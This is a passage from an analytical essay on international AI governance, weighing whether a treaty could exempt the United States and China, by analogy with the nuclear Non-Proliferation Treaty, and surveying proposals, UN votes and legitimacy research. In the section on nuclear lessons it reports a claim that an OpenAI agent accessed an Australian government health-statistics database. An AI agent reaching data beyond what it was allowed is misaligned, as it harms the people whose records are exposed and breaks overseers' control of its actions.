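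In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). An exemption that left China permanently behind might satisfy the United States and most small countries, but China would still refuse it.

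### Unequal rights in return for duties

Others would accept inequality only if the leaders took on enforceable obligations in return. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers one of the more detailed schemes of this kind. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulated its developers to a common standard, and would also promote research and share benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the check. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not evade the ban for long by stockpiling them. They also make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the ban would not affect ordinary computing.

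Exporters formally have to meet the same standard as importers. But the penalty, losing access to chips, can hurt only importers, because Nvidia would hardly stop supplying American data centres if the United States failed its inspection. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, and concedes that people may criticise the chip agreement, as they do the NPT, for dividing countries unfairly. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield replies that chip controls already exist, and that under the new agreement a country could at least regain access by accepting inspection. The comparison with present American policy is fair, but it sets a low standard for legitimacy.

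A bargain that gave other countries more would probably include shared benefits, inspection of the two exempt countries and an end date. Access to models over the internet is the cheapest benefit to provide and the easiest to withdraw. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access in China. Copies of a model would be much harder to take back, but a recipient could remove the safeguards, and the exemption was meant to limit who has such models. Data centres on the recipients' territory might be better, since those countries would still have the hardware if the exempt countries broke their promise.

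The United States and China could also accept the same inspections as everyone else while remaining exempt from revocation. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests that AI governance should include mechanisms to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves. It draws this lesson from the nuclear regime, in which states with nuclear weapons or vetoes can protect themselves and their allies from referral and sanctions. Even without a penalty, inspections would warn other countries about a dangerous model. They would also address commercial complaints like those West Germany and Japan once made about nuclear inspections.

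The NPT's exemption continues unless all five beneficiaries agree to amend it. An AI exemption could instead lapse after five years unless two thirds of the other members renewed it. The superpowers would then have to show what they had done in return. But the other members would be no better able to punish an American developer after the exemption lapsed, so the developer might remain exempt in practice. The deadline would matter mainly if developers needed lawful status, for instance because foreign customers or insurers insisted on a valid licence.

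### The same rules or none

Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group think tank, urges India in *India's AI Gambit* (mid-2025) to lead developing countries in proposing an "inverse" Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike the original, it would exempt no country. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁸ operations, and expert auditors would check compliance. The cap would last ten years at first, with reviews every five. Countries would also set up a shared international laboratory for science, health and climate research, and India, Brazil and South Africa would host training centres for their regions. The proposal is Waslekar's own, not Indian government policy.

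The rule formally treats all countries the same, but it would constrain the leaders first. Waslekar puts the cap at 100,000 times what India's language models used at the time, so India could catch up for years without reaching it. The cap is also 100 times the threshold in California's frontier AI law. However, Belfield cites a projection that training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, twenty times the cap.

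It would probably bind American developers well before Chinese ones. In the earlier calculation, a cluster worth 100,000 Nvidia H100s performed 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Reaching the cap in the same time would take about 4.3 million H100s, nearly five times the processing power of all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing could therefore sign at little immediate cost, and Washington would suspect an attempt to let China catch up. The cap would also weaken as developers learned to build better models with the same computing power, and a review every five years is slow for this field. (Waslekar adds a limit of 10²¹ operations for running a model, but does not say whether it applies to each answer, each second or something else.)

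Waslekar thinks the American and Chinese governments may be more receptive than people expect, because both are wary of giving a few corporations too much control. That hope is reasonable for governments in general, but the American government has since resisted even much weaker international arrangements.

Countries that refused unequal rules have won fairer ones before, but it took years. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the United States, Germany and Britain proposed a permanent court on which the great powers would always have a judge while other countries took turns. The Brazilian delegate, Ruy Barbosa, insisted on equal rights for every state. The conference could not agree on how to choose the judges, and the court never opened. Its successor began work in 1922, after governments had agreed to have the judges elected by both the League of Nations' Council, where the great powers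 had permanent seats, and its Assembly, where every member had a vote. The great powers usually had a judge on the new court anyway. Barbosa's side got a fairer rule after fifteen years without a court. A similar delay in agreeing on rules for AI would be much more dangerous if Waslekar is right that AI may soon surpass human intelligence.

### What governments have asked for

The United States rejects a binding AI regime, so it has not asked for a special place in one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy (paraphrased in the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead, the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies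 (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September 2026 Kratsios warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, New York University, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Washington does accept voluntary texts. It refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later. The economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar argues that it rejected the Paris text because it could lead to supranational constraints, and accepted the Indian one because it was wholly voluntary (Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*). The shift away from safety may also have helped. The New Delhi declaration did not contain the word "safety", according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*,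 whereas the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, mentioned AI safety 15 times.

China has taken nearly the opposite line in public. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). In July 2026 it launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). At the Security Council in September, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology (Jiemian News, *中方强调AI发展不应政治化*, 2026). In October China published a "Xiong'an Vision" calling for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

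China's offers understandably appeal to countries left out of AI governance. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. China offers these countries a seat and cheap models, which address fair procedure and shared benefits. But its offers don't include letting a foreign inspector enter a Chinese laboratory or an international body close one. A country might reasonably prefer China's terms to American indifference and still have no protection against a Chinese developer.

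A vote on 25 November 2026 showed how divided the other members are. A UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in convening discussions of non-military AI in development, so the vote did not test support for binding rules on developers. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before its discussions had begun.

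The developing countries were not united either. Cuba wanted them to have a meaningful role in setting the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates already given to the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue. Governments that can't afford to attend benefit less from having an equal vote.

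India has tried to take a position between the superpowers. Singh and colleagues describe its "third way", which puts access to AI and its use in health, farming and education ahead of controls on frontier models. They report that 92 countries, including both superpowers, backed the New Delhi declaration (Nawar gives 86). They also think India's summit raised a new concern, that governance might entrench the existing concentration of technology. India's experience outside the NPT would make it an awkward party to another treaty with a closed list of privileged states. But its government has not adopted Waslekar's cap, and it gained wide agreement partly because it did not ask any country to stop anything.

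Brazil has put more weight on the UN. In July 2025 it hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, where the group, which includes China, India and Russia, issued a joint statement that placed the UN at the centre of global AI governance. The statement commits Brazil more clearly to a fair procedure than to equal penalties.

Middle powers, including Canada, have talked of acting together since Canadian prime minister Mark Carney spoke at Davos in January 2026. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) suggests that such a coalition could work on transparency, incident reporting and red lines for certain uses of AI while it waits for relations among the great powers to improve. This modest approach is probably sensible. A coalition that had already agreed on such rules could ask more of the superpowers than countries negotiating one by one.

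### How people respond to unequal rules

Evidence on attitudes to unequal institutions comes mostly from other fields. *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (Martin Binder and Monika Heupel, 2015) analysed what governments said about the Council in General Assembly debates. Criticism far outweighed praise, and it concerned the Council's procedures more than its performance. The balance did not worsen over the years studied. Governments still campaign hard for the Council's ten elected seats, so states can apparently resent a body for decades and still want to join it.

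In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg described international bodies with different qualities to ordinary citizens in four countries. Both how the bodies made decisions and what they achieved affected people's trust in them, and fairness mattered in each. An AI regime that exempted the United States and China could therefore recover some support by preventing accidents, though the experiment can't show how much.

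A laboratory game comes closer to the choice between unequal rules and no rules. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had one player propose how to divide ten points with another, who could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. The proposer could either keep eight points and give two, or choose a single alternative. When the alternative was an even split, 44 per cent of players rejected the 8–2 offer, but only 9 per cent did when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten.

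Governments have to think about their security, unlike people playing for small sums. But if governments react at all similarly, their acceptance of an exemption may depend largely on whether they believe the superpowers could have accepted equal rules. In 1968 nobody seriously expected the five nuclear powers to disarm. It would be harder to argue that the United States and China could not accept limits on AI systems they have yet to build.

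Voters may also care less about other countries' failures than diplomats assume. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz's *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014) found that few people wanted their own country to change its emissions just because others had. An unpunished American breach might therefore not persuade people elsewhere to abandon safety rules, although the companies bound by those rules would surely complain.

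### Which nuclear lessons carry over

The five nuclear-weapon states already had their weapons when the NPT opened for signature, so their exemption recognised a situation nobody could undo. An AI exemption would permit something new, which makes it harder to justify. It should also be less necessary, since a government can more easily agree not to develop a capability than to destroy one it already has. Emery-Xu and colleagues are less hopeful, because developing a technology is harder to monitor than deploying it, and harder to reverse if somebody breaks the rules.

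The danger of accidents makes the exemption much harder to justify. A frontier model can do harm abroad without anyone intending it, whereas an American warhead in its silo does little harm to countries without nuclear weapons, even if they fear it. Other members could therefore obey every rule and still be exposed to harm from the exempt developers. Australia's prime minister said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the Security Council on the same day that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

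How much an exemption for the United States and China would reduce safety depends on how many AI developers other countries have. Suppose seven American or Chinese companies build frontier AI, and any company causes an average of one serious accident a century if it is outside the rules and a fifth as many if it is under them. The table gives the expected number of accidents in a century, and all the figures are invented.

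| Companies in other countries | No rules | United States and China exempt | Same rules for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7.6 | 2 |
| 30 | 37 | 13 | 7.4 |

With three other companies, the exempt regime prevents 2.4 accidents, less than a third of the 8 that equal rules would prevent. With thirty, it prevents 24 of a possible 29.6, about four fifths. The nuclear treaty was more like the second case, since many countries might have built a bomb. Frontier AI now looks more like the first, because most of it is in the two countries that would be exempt. It could move towards the second if chips spread and training becomes cheaper. The figures in the last column also depend on the superpowers obeying equal rules. If they would refuse to join, the exemption has to be compared with no rules, and it is slightly better even in the first row.

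AI's civilian uses could make an exemption for the United States and China either harder or easier for other countries to accept. The NPT could offer its members nuclear power while denying them bombs, but the same AI model may help both a hospital and an army. Countries that had to give up frontier development would therefore lose more than those that gave up nuclear weapons, and they would depend on foreign companies for much more than electricity. However, most of them will never train a frontier model. If they could rely on using the best ones at a reasonable price, they might care little who was allowed to build them. One of Emery-Xu and colleagues' main tests of whether a club could last is whether people can enjoy the benefits without receiving the dangerous technology.

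Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a commercial product developed mostly by private companies, so an exemption would also be a commercial privilege. A French company would have to pay for tests and wait for approval, while an American competitor would do neither. Bengio lists the concentration of power among the main threats from AI, alongside misuse and loss of control, and a treaty that protected a few rich companies from competition could concentrate power further.

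One advantage of private ownership is that other governments can deal with the companies directly. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to Singh and colleagues. A company exempt from international revocation could still be subject to other countries' laws. For example, the European Union could exempt the American government from a treaty duty and still require an American company to pass a safety test before selling in Europe. This protection would be incomplete, because a company can train a dangerous model without selling it.

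Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz points out that AI has no equivalent of the consensus that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. A government that doubts the risk will see little benefit in a safety regime and will probably see an exemption as ordinary protectionism. A serious accident would probably change more minds than better drafting of the rules, and if an exempt developer caused it, the exemption might not last.

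### An open exemption or a tacit one

An exemption written into the treaty at least lets the other members know what they are accepting and demand duties in return. It also keeps the body's conduct consistent with the treaty. But the beneficiaries can defend the exemption as a right for decades, as the five nuclear-weapon states have done with theirs.

If the treaty bound everyone equally and nobody enforced it against the superpowers, they would give nothing in return for their privilege. But the rule would still legally bind them. A later American president might decide to obey it, and campaigners could cite it in Congress or, if Congress had written it into law, in court. People who believe that treaties work through domestic politics would therefore prefer an equal rule that is sometimes broken to an unequal one that everybody obeys.

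An unwritten exemption is harder to contain than a formal one. Suppose the regime overlooks a forbidden training run by an American company and, a year later, revokes a French company's licence for the same thing. France would have a strong argument for refusing to comply, and the European Union is large enough to back that refusal. India might then ask for the same treatment, followed by Saudi Arabia, until only countries without powerful allies were still bound. India's nuclear waiver took more than thirty years and a formal decision by 45 governments, but an unwritten exemption could spread each time the regime chose not to punish a violation.
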